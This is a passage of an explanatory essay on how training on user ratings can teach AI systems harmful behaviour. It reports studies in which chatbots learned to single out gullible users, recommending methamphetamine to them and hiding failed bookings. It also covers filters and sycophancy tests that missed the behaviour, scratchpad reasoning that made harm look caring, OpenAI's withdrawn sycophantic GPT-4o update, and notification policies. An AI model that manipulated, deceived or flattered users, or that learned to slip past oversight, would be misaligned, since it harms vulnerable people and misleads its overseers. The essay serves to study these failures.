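The chatbot receives the notes and the message, with no label marking the user as "gameable", and training strengthens whatever association exists between that text and the ratings. When the researchers asked a trained chatbot whether to try methamphetamine for the first time, it advised firmly against it. It recommended the drug when they added notes that described the user only as depending on the chatbot's guidance and taking its words as absolute truth.

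Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with other cues, because the word "gullible" is so close in meaning to "easy to manipulate" that it might have shown the chatbot which users to target. In one version, the two groups differed only in their favourite colour. The notes for a gameable user might mention a lucky red armband, and those for an ordinary user a blue stress ball. The chatbot learned to give harmful replies to users who liked red, and it did so faster than with the original notes. The researchers think that mentioning gullibility explicitly may have made the safety-trained model more careful at first, so that it tried fewer harmful replies.

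Other versions removed the notes. If the opening message made the user's type fairly clear, the chatbot again learned faster than before. If the difference was subtle, it struggled to separate the groups after one message but had no trouble after two. In the hardest version, both groups sent the same opening message, so the chatbot could distinguish them only by how they responded during the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of those with ordinary users.

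These checks show that a chatbot can pick up arbitrary or subtle cues, but half of the users in them were gameable, which makes the task easier. In the invented example, suppose a particular user is gameable with probability p. Compared with candour, flattery raises approval by 0.65 if the user is gameable and lowers it by 0.20 if not. The expected change is therefore 0.65p − 0.20(1 − p), which is positive when p is above about 0.24. When half of all users are gameable, flattery raises expected approval by default, and the chatbot needs cues only to recognise the users who are not gameable. When 2% are gameable, a cue must be about 15 times as common among them as among other users before flattering those who show it raises expected approval.

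The error rates from the hardest version would be far too high for a population in which only 2% of users are gameable. If the chatbot flattered 75% of the 20 gameable users and 20% of the 980 others, its approval rate would be about 66.3%, which is lower than if it were candid with everyone. Further training would then favour flattering fewer people. Williams and colleagues likewise expect the error rates to depend on the share of gameable users. The 2% result was obtained with notes that described the users' characters quite openly, so it is uncertain how well a chatbot would find such a small group from faint cues.

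The outcome resembles a "backdoor", a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Attackers usually create backdoors by tampering with a model or its training data, but here ordinary training on ratings created the backdoor, and the trigger is a type of user. Williams and colleagues add that users might also create a backdoor, on purpose or by accident, if their ratings consistently reward bad behaviour towards people with their own profile.

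Paid annotators are harder to target because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators have on average. They lose this protection if they are also the ones chatting with the model, because their messages reveal information about them.

### Safety data and filters

The researchers tried continuing safety training while the chatbot learned from its users, adding examples of good and bad replies from two public collections, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF. This reduced harm slightly in some settings, but it helped little even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. This is probably because the two kinds of training don't conflict. The chatbot can learn to answer the safety examples properly and still encourage a gameable user's gambling, because it can use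 the notes about the user to distinguish the two situations.

The second remedy uses GPT-4o-mini to screen the conversations before each update and reject harmful ones, whatever their rating. The team tried a general question about harm, a long list of principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples, so that training would discourage them. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and the benefits of the stricter scale and negative examples did not add up when the two were combined.

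In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking at all. When one user wanted tickets to an international film festival, it replied that reading subtitles through several films can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. A customer with a false booking finds out on arriving without a ticket, but one who decides not to go may never learn that the system was down. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) compares the process to whack-a-mole. The ratings still reward manipulation, so when a developer removes one form, another can appear that is harder to detect.

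The researchers had not expected the filter to do so badly, because its input included the failed bookings and its instructions named hiding an error as an example of deception. They found two causes. In the booking and advice settings, the filter missed the subtler harmful nudges, which stayed in the training data. In the therapy and politics settings, it caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful.

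The second cause may matter more for other attempts to clean up training data. Suppose a filter accepts every reply with a harm score of up to 2 out of 5. A reply that scores 1.8 because it is a little too indulgent may get a better rating than one that scores 1.2. Both pass the filter, and the chatbot learns that indulgence raises its ratings. It can then become even more indulgent and produce replies far worse than any it trained on. In therapy talk, the filter eventually rejected almost 100% of conversations. Williams and colleagues conclude that removing every harmful example may not be enough if slightly worse replies consistently get higher ratings than slightly better ones.

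The same filter works better on a chatbot's replies than on its training data, at least where the harm is overt. It could have blocked most of the harmful replies in therapy talk and politics, but far fewer in the other two settings, where it had trouble detecting the harm.

After Carroll's talk, someone asked whether a model could identify gameable users so that developers could leave them out of training. Carroll thought this might be possible but had not worked it out. It would work in the invented example, because the other 980 users rate candour highest, so training on their ratings would not teach the chatbot to flatter. The metric would also become more accurate, even though it counted fewer people. But this approach can't help with bookings, because every user there is gameable.

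### Why standard tests missed the change

The researchers ran their trained chatbots through public tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. One sycophancy test measures whether the model's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user suggests a right or wrong answer. Another measures whether the model's feedback on a poem, an argument or a solution to a maths problem becomes more positive when the user claims to like the piece or to have written it. In the toxicity test, the model completes each of 400 unfinished sentences 25 times.

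Sycophancy and toxicity scores often barely changed, even when all the training users were gameable. Both rose slightly after training on therapy talk or politics. After training on advice, sycophancy fell even though the chatbot was persuading more people to do harmful things. When only 2% of the therapy users were gameable, the scores did not differ from the original model's. Adding safety data improved the scores further, but the chatbot behaved about as harmfully in therapy talk as before, so a developer who relied on these tests would have wrongly concluded that the safety data worked.

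Averaging across users is part of the reason tests miss this behaviour. If a chatbot behaves harmfully with 2% of users and properly with the rest, a test on 100 typical users has about a 13% chance of including no gameable users. But enlarging these benchmarks would not help, because they contain no gameable users. A quiz question, for example, doesn't include notes about a dependent patient, so it doesn't trigger the learned behaviour.

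The tests also measured something slightly different from what the chatbots had learned. Encouraging someone to gamble has little in common with accepting a wrong quiz answer, and neither requires toxic language. The harmful behaviour did carry over to new topics within a setting, and sometimes to other settings. For example, a chatbot trained on advice consistently lied about bookings.

A better test would include the cues that trigger the behaviour. Williams and colleagues guessed that their chatbots would look much more sycophantic and toxic if every test question came with the traits of a gameable user. When a reader asked whether a company could run the tests separately on the notes it holds about each user, Williams replied in *All of Marcus Williams's Comments + Replies* that this would be cheap enough to do occasionally and would probably detect some but not all of the harm. Outside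 testers would find it harder because they don't have the notes or the company's training conversations.

### What the reasoning traces showed

The researchers asked a therapy chatbot trained with 10% gameable users to plan its replies in a "scratchpad" that the user couldn't see, which it had not done during training. If it had learned to exploit people knowingly, its plans might show that. Planning might also lead it to notice that it was about to do harm, and to stop.

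The chatbot's written reasoning almost never steered it away from harmful recommendations. In one test, the notes stated that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die painfully if he took methamphetamine. The chatbot still recommended it in 19 of 20 attempts. The remaining attempt was the only case in the analysis in which the reasoning stopped it from making a harmful recommendation.

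The plans rarely stated bad intent openly. One mentioned exploiting a user's vulnerabilities and keeping control over him, but nearly all the others justified the harmful advice as good for the user. For a restaurant owner with a methamphetamine addiction, the plan was to help him feel worthy and keep his job, to present the drug as the way to do so, and to avoid mentioning its negative consequences. When the notes described him as less dependent, the chatbot planned to warn him about relapsing and suggested exercise or meditation.

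Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", by analogy with people who invent elaborate justifications for what they already want to do. Anyone trying to catch manipulation by searching the models' plans for hostile intentions would have missed most of the harmful conversations, because the plans read like those of a caring therapist with terrible judgement. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) also found motivated reasoning in models whose instructions conflicted with what training had rewarded, even though the reinforcement learning did not directly reward or penalise the written reasoning.

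These traces are weaker evidence about what goes on inside the model. The researchers acknowledge that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it arrives at an answer. Milder prompts had also produced only vague plans, so they used an unusually forceful one that told the chatbot to keep questioning its own motives until it reached the root of them. The chatbot may have produced some of the more sinister motives to satisfy that prompt.

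### How far the results apply to real users

The simulated users are the experiment's main weakness, because the rater's instructions practically determine which replies will win. A gameable therapy user approves of harmful encouragement because the researchers told the rater that the user wants it. For booking customers, the researchers told the rater that the user doesn't like errors, and they even told the chatbot that users won't know about an error unless it mentions one. The experiment therefore can't measure how often real people reward such behaviour.

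The settings are artificial in other ways too. A real booking tool doesn't fail every time, and people who take up smoking or skip their medicine don't reliably have a good experience. Williams and colleagues concede both points, but reply that they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible situations and don't claim to know how common it would be. They argue that it could emerge even if only a small minority of real users gave ratings of this kind, because the chatbot would learn to identify them. This argument is fairly convincing for therapy talk, where they tested a small minority of gameable users. For advice on actions, every simulated user was gameable, so they only suggest that the same would happen.

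In three of the settings, the chatbot and the rater began as copies of the same model, so the chatbot may have learned replies that appeal to that model more than they would to any person. The advice setting eases this concern somewhat, because a different model, GPT-4o-mini, gave the ratings there and the chatbot still became manipulative.

The team repeated the experiments with Google's Gemma-2 models, in versions with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Harmful behaviour increased significantly in these models, although the researchers had spent less effort adjusting the training to suit them. So the results don't depend on a quirk of Llama, and they hold for a model more than three times its size. The objection about simulated users still applies, because the raters were also language models in these runs.

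The conversations were short, with one or two replies from the chatbot. Longer conversations give a chatbot more chances to learn about a user and influence them, so the results probably understate the harm. But when the team tried conversations of up to ten steps, it found no significant increase in harm. Training was unstable at that length, so the team attributes the result to its method. It expects better methods to produce more effective manipulation, though the experiment provides no evidence for this.

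Williams and colleagues did not run the same test on real people, citing the cost and the ethical problems. It would have meant repeatedly deploying a chatbot that might be learning to encourage its users' addictions. They point instead to *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024), in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people judging their answers to factual and coding questions. They argue that annotators should be harder to game than users, so the effect on users could be larger. Wen and colleagues' study makes it more plausible that real people's ratings can reward deception, but it isn't evidence about targeting, because the models had no information about individual annotators to exploit.

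There are also hints from commercial products. Williams and colleagues noticed that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm came from some of the few platforms publicly known to train on forms of user feedback. One was an app from Chai Research, which had published a method for training chatbots to be more engaging. Screenshots in press reports resembled what the researchers had seen in their experiments. A few cases can't establish that the training was responsible, particularly since other companies may use this kind of feedback without disclosing it. Better evidence about real users' ratings came in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o.

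## The GPT-4o update that users rated highly and OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had trained it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the users who tried it before the launch seemed to like it. The episode is therefore evidence about real people's ratings, which Williams and colleagues had to simulate.

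OpenAI published two accounts of the update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* came out within days of the withdrawal and attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* followed on 2 May 2025 with details of the training and the tests.

### How the training changed

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on how OpenAI weights these signals.

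The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. It also used fresher data and changed memory, the details that ChatGPT keeps about a user from earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably added to the problem, because users sometimes prefer a more agreeable reply.

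Changes to the weights of training signals can together teach a model to flatter, even if each change is harmless alone. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user approval gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and approval has 0.2, the candid reply scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. Raising the weight of approval to 0.3, and lowering the primary signal's to 0.7, leaves the candid reply just ahead, at 0.71 to 0.69. With approval at 0.4, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68. Two changes that each add 0.1 to the weight of approval would therefore look fine when tested separately, but a model trained with both would learn to flatter.

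OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Neither post gives the actual weights or reports retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so how much of the flattery came from the ratings is uncertain. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They give a simpler explanation, reporting that the company's teams traced the problem to training that gave too much weight to conversations users had liked.

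### Why the update passed its tests

Before a launch, OpenAI runs a new model on sets of test questions, checks its safety and has experienced staff talk to it. It then runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users.

The April update did well on the test questions, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy. The safety checks that could block a launch mostly dealt with malicious users. In the A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI launched the update despite these concerns because the test results were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

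Four unnamed employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test preferred the replies of this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had found that HH felt off, and three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, unless the discussion took place outside the formal tests.

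OpenAI has confirmed less about return visits. Its second post lists "usage patterns" among the metrics OpenAI compares in A/B tests, but gives no figures for this update. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said on the record that the company began tracking how often people use the product in early 2023. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, said the company also looks at return visits, which it takes as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful.

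Whether users return is a proxy for usefulness, but people may also return because they enjoy praise. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe an earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed another 981 people for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. Still, the finding suggests that a rise in use is weak evidence that people are better off.

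### The withdrawal

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Many users complained straight away. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the chatbot replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge printed what it said was the leaked wording, which dropped an instruction to match the user's "vibe" and added one to avoid sycophantic flattery. OpenAI's posts mention the change but do not include the text. On Monday the company began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about a day.

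The restored version, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify as an update from late March, may have had a milder form of the same problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and the March update was one of them. OpenAI kept it because it had made the chatbot better at maths, science and coding.

The complaints and the A/B test results could both be accurate. An average can rise even if a vocal minority dislikes the change. People may also enjoy a flattering reply at first but tire of flattery after many replies, and a thumbs-up records only the first reaction. OpenAI acknowledged this when it said it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

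### Whether the model singled out particular users

The April update seems to have raised approval mainly by flattering users, who liked the replies more than they should have. Something other than the update is unlikely to have caused the rise, because an A/B test compares two groups over the same period. Some of the approval may have been deserved, since the update also included changes that OpenAI meant as improvements, and the test could not separate their effect from that of the flattery.

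No evidence found so far shows that the model learned to single out particular users, as the simulated chatbots did when 2% of their users were gameable. The flattery seems to have been widespread, and even a user mocking the model received it. If most users had preferred candour, flattering everyone would have lowered approval. The favourable A/B test suggests that many ordinary users liked the flattery, at least briefly, or that the update's other changes made up for it. Either way, the model could gain approval without telling users apart.

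General flattery doesn't rule out targeting, because a model could flatter everyone somewhat and a few people much more. OpenAI's most relevant remark is that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, although the company has no evidence that memory "broadly increases it". This pattern could come from an effect confined to a small group of users, or from occasional errors unrelated to the kind of user.

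OpenAI could investigate by sending the same messages, with different users' memories attached, to both the April update and the version before it. Suppose the older version endorses a risky plan in 10% of its replies, whether the memory describes a dependent user or an independent one. If the update endorses the plan in 30% of replies for both, it has become more sycophantic in general. If the rates are 60% for dependent users and 12% for independent ones, it has learned to treat them differently. The test needs the older version as a baseline because that model may already have treated the two groups differently.

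To find out whether the ratings caused this difference, OpenAI would also have to train a version without the thumbs signal and see whether the gap shrank. It could check the rating logs to see whether dependent users had approved of such replies more often. Because the relevant cue might be one nobody would think of, analysts could search for patterns among half the users and check them on the other half to guard against coincidences. Outsiders can run the first test with artificial memories on any model they can access, but only OpenAI has the logs and the intermediate versions.

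### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch. It said expert impressions could be enough to block one, even when an A/B test looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. Under these rules, the testers' doubts could have stopped the April launch. However, the measures depend on someone noticing a problem, and a tester without a gameable user's history might never see how the model behaves with such a user.

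OpenAI also said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. This should help with flattery that people tire of, but it would help less with users who have grown attached to the chatbot, because they may report being satisfied for months. The same post promised more personalisation, including a choice of default personalities. Users who ask for a friendlier chatbot have at least chosen it, unlike users who get flattery because a model has inferred that they will reward it.

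According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. ChatGPT also began to suggest breaks during long sessions. The MIT lab that had worked on the earlier study found the model much better in simulated mental health crises, but still weak at responding to people who felt addicted to chatbots. OpenAI analyzed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so these shares correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

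Some users found GPT-5 cold. Four employees told the reporters that in October 2025 Turley announced a "Code Orange" to all staff, warning of intense competition and saying that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. If staff choose between versions by their effect on daily use, they select for whatever brings people back, much as population-based training did in the news simulation, even though the company's goal is not a reward signal for the model.

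### A test of manipulation with 10,101 people

Google DeepMind has run two large studies of how a model's replies affect people, which sycophancy tests don't measure because they only check how the model talks. The first, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view on a public policy, how to divide money between two fictional investment funds, or which of two fictional food supplements they preferred. They then learned more and gave their view again.

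A third of the participants read cards that mostly favoured one side. The others talked to the model for at least five exchanges. For half of these participants, the model had instructions to argue for a given side without deceiving. For the rest, it had instructions to use specific manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. The table gives the share of people who began on the opposite side and switched, calculated from the study's counts.

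| Subject | Cards | Model with a goal only | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In policy and finance, the model changed significantly more minds than the cards did, but instructing it to manipulate made no significant difference to how many people switched. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative technique with that instruction and 8.8% without it. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of mind, and casting doubt on other sources of information with more. Counting manipulative techniques therefore doesn't measure a model's influence on people. The switching rate doesn't isolate manipulation either, because it includes people persuaded by sound arguments. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that talking to the model may have helped people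 understand the technical details of the investments.

The researchers also ran conversations with simulated participants, in which the techniques appeared about twice as often as with real ones, in 64.5% and 22.3% of replies. They attribute this to differences in how real and simulated people converse. Given this gap, exact rates from experiments with simulated users may not hold for real ones.

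This design could easily miss a targeted effect. In the policy conversations where the model had only a goal, 508 people began on the opposite side. Suppose 2% of them, about ten people, were especially susceptible. Changing all ten minds instead of the usual 46% would raise the overall rate by about one percentage point, which is within the margin of error of about four points either way. The researchers found different outcomes in India than in Britain and the United States, but they had defined those groups in advance and recruited thousands of people in each. That comparison also pooled people who talked to the model with people who read cards, so it does not show that the model was more persuasive in one country.

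### Five days with a personalised model

The second study gave some chatbots information about their users, which a targeting policy would need. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 992 people who each discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot kept no memory between sessions, a second group's received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third group's was given their answers to a long survey about their life, personality and values.

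People felt closer to the chatbot with each session, but personalisation made no detectable difference. Average closeness was 4.16 without it, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the survey. Participants did notice the personalisation, since both personalised groups felt that the chatbot knew them much better. In a test of over-reliance, participants listed uses for a paperclip and could copy suggestions from an AI. Half of the suggestions were impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. The three groups accepted similar numbers of impossible suggestions.

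In exploratory analyses, people whose chatbot had a memory accepted an average of about 0.5 more plausible suggestions, and the amount they revealed about themselves grew faster over the five days. If that second result holds up, a chatbot with a memory would gradually collect more of the cues that targeting requires. Both personalised groups also reported following less of the chatbot's advice after the first session. But the memory chatbot had nothing to remember at that point, so the researchers suspect that the different wording of its instructions caused the difference.

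These mostly null results are reassuring about personalisation itself, at least over five days and with a chatbot instructed not to escalate emotions. They are much weaker evidence about targeting. With about 330 people in each group, a 2% minority would be six or seven people. Even if their closeness to the chatbot rose by two standard deviations, the group's average would rise by only 0.04 standard deviations, and the team had planned the study to detect a difference of 0.3. More importantly, nothing in the trial rewarded the chatbot for approval or return visits, so nothing trained it to learn which users to flatter. Akbulut and colleagues leave the combination of sycophancy and personalisation to future research, and the manipulation study does the same for personalised techniques aimed at vulnerable people.

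A trial that could detect a targeted effect would need a model trained on user ratings, the same model before that training, and many participants from the group at risk. Recruiting such people to expose them to a model that may exploit them is hard to justify. Replaying old messages with different memories attached avoids this problem because nobody receives the replies, but it shows only what the model would have written, not how people would have reacted. A large company would also have enough cases to study, since even a group as small as the 0.15% of ChatGPT users who showed signs of heightened attachment would contain more than a million people.

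## Push notification systems trained to bring users back

A push notification appears on the phone's screen while the app is closed, so the policy that sends it can affect whether the user opens the app at all. A large social network may have hundreds of possible notifications for one person, such as a friend's new post or a comment on one of their own. It sends only a few, because people turn notifications off when they get too many. A learned policy usually chooses which ones to send, and the platform judges that policy mainly by how often people open the app.

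### How Facebook's Horizon decides

Facebook used models to estimate how likely a user was to click a notification and how likely it was to lead to a "meaningful interaction". It used to combine these estimates into a score and filter notifications by it. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) explains that this score missed results that appear long after the decision and didn't measure a notification's causal effect.

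For certain types of notification, Facebook replaced the score with a policy trained on Horizon, its reinforcement learning platform. The policy sends or drops each possible notification for a person in turn, based on data about the person and the notification. It receives a reward when the person is active on Facebook or interacts with others there, and a penalty for every notification it sends.

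The policy uses a form of Q-learning, like the simulated recommender that polarised its users. A neural network estimates Q(send) and Q(drop), the total future reward to expect after each choice. The policy sends the notification if

1 / (1 + e^(−d)) ≥ threshold, where d = Q(send) − Q(drop)

The left side is a logistic function, which turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1 and equals 0.5 when the two choices are equally good. The policy sends whenever this number reaches the threshold, rather than using it as the probability of sending.

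Suppose the threshold is 0.6, which requires Q(send) to exceed Q(drop) by about 0.41. For someone who uses Facebook every day, Q(send) might be 6.1 and Q(drop) 6.0, because they will return either way. The function gives 0.52, so the policy drops the notification. For an occasional user, the values might be 2.5 and 1.5, which gives 0.73, so the policy sends it. Ranking people by Q(send) alone would have favoured the daily user. The formula therefore selects notifications by the effect of sending them, as long as both estimates are right.

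A separate controller adjusts the threshold so that the new policy sends about the same proportion of notifications as the old one. This makes the comparison fairer, since the new policy can't gain much by sending more, but it also means the comparison can't show whether the old volume was too high. Gauci and colleagues report a significant improvement in activity and meaningful interactions, but give no figures.

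### Learning from old logs

A new policy has no record of its own decisions, so developers first train it on the logs of the policy it will replace. These logs show what happened after each decision, but not what would have happened after the opposite decision. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) points out another gap, since people who allow notifications are more engaged than the marginal users whose behaviour platforms most want to influence.

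Old logs can make a useless notification look effective. Suppose the old policy sent notifications mainly to people it expected to return, 80% of whom did, and rarely notified another group, 30% of whom returned. If the new policy's state lacks the information the old policy used to tell these groups apart, the network will estimate a much higher value for sending, even if the notifications changed nothing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists "sequential exchangeability" among the conditions for giving such estimates a causal meaning, which roughly requires the recorded history to account for whatever influenced both the decision and the outcome.

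Operators can weaken this bias by making some decisions at random. Facebook did so with the Horizon policy and retrained it every day on tens of millions of decisions. In the live test, the policy at first matched the old system, then overtook it once it was learning from its own data. Gauci and colleagues connect this pattern with "extrapolation error", in which a network assigns unrealistic values to choices that are missing from its logs.

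Horizon also uses logs to predict how a policy will do before anyone deploys it. One method reweights past decisions. If the old policy had a 20% chance of sending a notification and the new one has an 80% chance, the logged result counts four times. Choices that the old policy rarely made get very large weights, which makes the prediction noisy, so a live test with randomly chosen users provides the decisive evidence.

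### The two agents of STEPS

Horizon's policy decides whether to send a notification when one comes up. *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes STEPS, a system that also decides when to look for one. ByteDance has fully deployed it on Douyin, its Chinese short-video app with over a billion users. The previous system planned each user's notifications the day before, using estimates of the causal effect of different frequencies and times, so it couldn't react to what the user did that day. Checking every user every few minutes would solve this, but it would take a great deal of computing.

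In STEPS, a "planning agent" chooses how long to wait until the next check, up to 24 hours. At that check, an "execution agent" decides whether to send a notification, and the planning agent schedules the next check. Events such as a followed creator going live can also start a check. A small filter cancels unpromising checks before the system does the computationally intensive work of ranking videos. It also blocks checks for some minutes after a notification or after the user opens the app unprompted.

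Both agents learn from a return, which adds up rewards from the present until the end of a period such as a day:

R = Σ (r⁺ − λr⁻)

Here r⁺ is the reward for activity, r⁻ records that the user has revoked the app's permission to send notifications, and λ is the weight given to r⁻. Suppose a notification raises the chance of activity by 2 percentage points and the chance that the user revokes permission by 3. If λ is 0.5, sending it is worth 0.02 − 0.015 = 0.005. If λ is 1, sending it is worth 0.02 − 0.03 = −0.01, so the agent should not send it. Zhang and colleagues varied λ randomly between 0 and 1 during training, so ByteDance can change it later without retraining.

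The execution agent gets a reward of 1 at the last check before the user becomes active, and 0 at every other check. Once the user has been active, further notifications that day earn no reward.

The planning agent is a decision transformer, a model that learns from logs which choices preceded which returns. Its operator supplies a high target return, and the model produces the waiting time that tended to precede such returns. It imitates the logs selectively, without estimating what another waiting time would have achieved. Zhang and colleagues had to change the standard design because its output did not depend on the target. Their version plans waits about 1.8 times as long for a target of 0 as for a target of 1, which matches the pattern in the logs. Some of that pattern may come only from the earlier system contacting active users more often.

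The execution agent also has a critic, which estimates the value of sending and of not sending, much as Horizon's network does. Training gives more weight to logged decisions with a higher estimated value than the alternative, so the agent can learn to avoid the old system's mistakes. The planning agent has no critic. Zhang and colleagues found that a critic could raise the best achievable performance, but that it was harder to tune and prone to reward hacking when the data was noisy. Planning is the noisier task, because many planned checks never lead to a notification and many other things affect whether the user comes.

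Noise in the critic's estimates matters because a policy that picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick one whose value is overestimated. If a critic compares 100 equally good waiting times, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest estimate will exceed the true value by about 0.125 on average. With only two choices, to send or not, the excess is about 0.03. This kind of reward hacking exploits the critic's errors rather than the users. Zhang and colleagues present it as a reason for their design but do not document a planner that did it.

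### What the test at Douyin measured

ByteDance compared the systems for 14 days on randomly assigned devices. The table gives changes relative to the system that planned a day ahead.

| System or part | Active days | Users who disabled push | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks at fixed intervals | −0.0670% | +0.0205% | +6.548% |
| STEPS as a whole | +0.2843% | −1.9089% | −79.42% |
| Contribution of the planning agent | +0.1808% | −0.9781% | −4.54% |
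| Contribution of the execution agent | +0.1035% | −0.6843% | – |
| Contribution of the filter | – | −0.2465% | −74.88% |

If the average user is active on 20 days a month, a gain of 0.2843% means one more active day a month for every 18 users. For every 10,000 people who would have disabled notifications under the old system, about 9,800 did so under STEPS. Gains of this size are normal for a mature platform. At Kuaishou, a rival app, the first version of the system in *HGenPush* (2026) raised the number of daily users by 0.126%. Zhang and colleagues call their improvements significant but give no confidence intervals, which matter when effects are this small.

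Because ByteDance assigned devices at random, visits that would have happened anyway can't explain the gain. However, both groups received notifications, so the result shows only that STEPS caused more active days than the old system did. To compare either system with sending nothing, ByteDance would need a holdout group that received no notifications.

### Where the reward could mislead

Zhang and colleagues report no case of STEPS raising its metric without improving the service, and the fall in disablement suggests that it didn't increase activity by pestering people. Planning also spread the notifications out. The share sent within 20 minutes of the previous one fell by 36%, and the median gap grew by 26%. But a policy could still earn a high return in several ways without serving users better.

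The system can take credit for visits that would have happened anyway. This does little harm in the execution agent, because its critic counts the reward for such a visit whether or not it sends a notification, so the reward cancels out. The planning agent makes no such comparison. Still, the system avoids the worst waste, because its filter cancels 86% of checks for the most active users and 79% for inactive ones. It cancels 67% for a group of highly active users in between, who are perhaps the most likely to be swayed by a reminder. Meta (2022) describes a similar correction at Instagram, where it sent fewer notifications to highly active users who would probably see the content by themselves.

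Counting active days also doesn't measure whether a visit was worthwhile. If a usually active user hadn't yet opened the app, the execution agent became more likely to send a notification as the day went on, peaking in the evening. It became less likely to notify people who seldom used the app. This makes sense as a way to cause visits, but a notification at 11 p.m. might only lead someone to watch something they would otherwise have watched at breakfast. If they also open the app the next day, Douyin records two active days instead of one, with hardly any extra use. The published results don't include time spent or satisfaction, so whether this happened is unknown.

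Disablement is an incomplete measure of annoyance because it misses users who are annoyed but don't change their settings. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* recommends also tracking muted and dismissed notifications, complaints and the risk that users will uninstall the app. Still, Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) acknowledges that models trained on engagement can show people the same creators too often, which makes notifications feel spammy and users more likely to disable them.

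A policy can lower disablement by annoying people less or by concentrating notifications on people who tolerate more annoyance. Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* describes a prediction of how likely a user is to turn off push notifications, based partly on how many notifications of that type the user has clicked and how long ago they were last active. Suppose a notification raises the chance of activity by 2 percentage points for both Ana and Ben. It raises the chance of disablement by 3 points for Ana but only 0.1 for Ben, who never changes his settings. If λ, the weight on disablement, is 1, notifying Ana scores −0.01 and notifying Ben scores 0.019. The policy therefore notifies Ben and not Ana, although he may be just as irritated.

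Like the chatbots that learned to flatter gameable users, such a policy would target users whose feedback doesn't show the harm. There is no evidence that STEPS does this, and some evidence that it doesn't. The training method that Zhang and colleagues chose for the execution agent cut the share of users who received more than 30 notifications a day by 9.3%. Some people evidently tolerate or ignore that many without revoking permission to send them.

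Driving away reluctant users would not help a policy in this test, because those who left would still count in their group. Over several years, though, the rate at which users turn off notifications could fall simply because the most easily annoyed people had already done so.

### LinkedIn's several objectives

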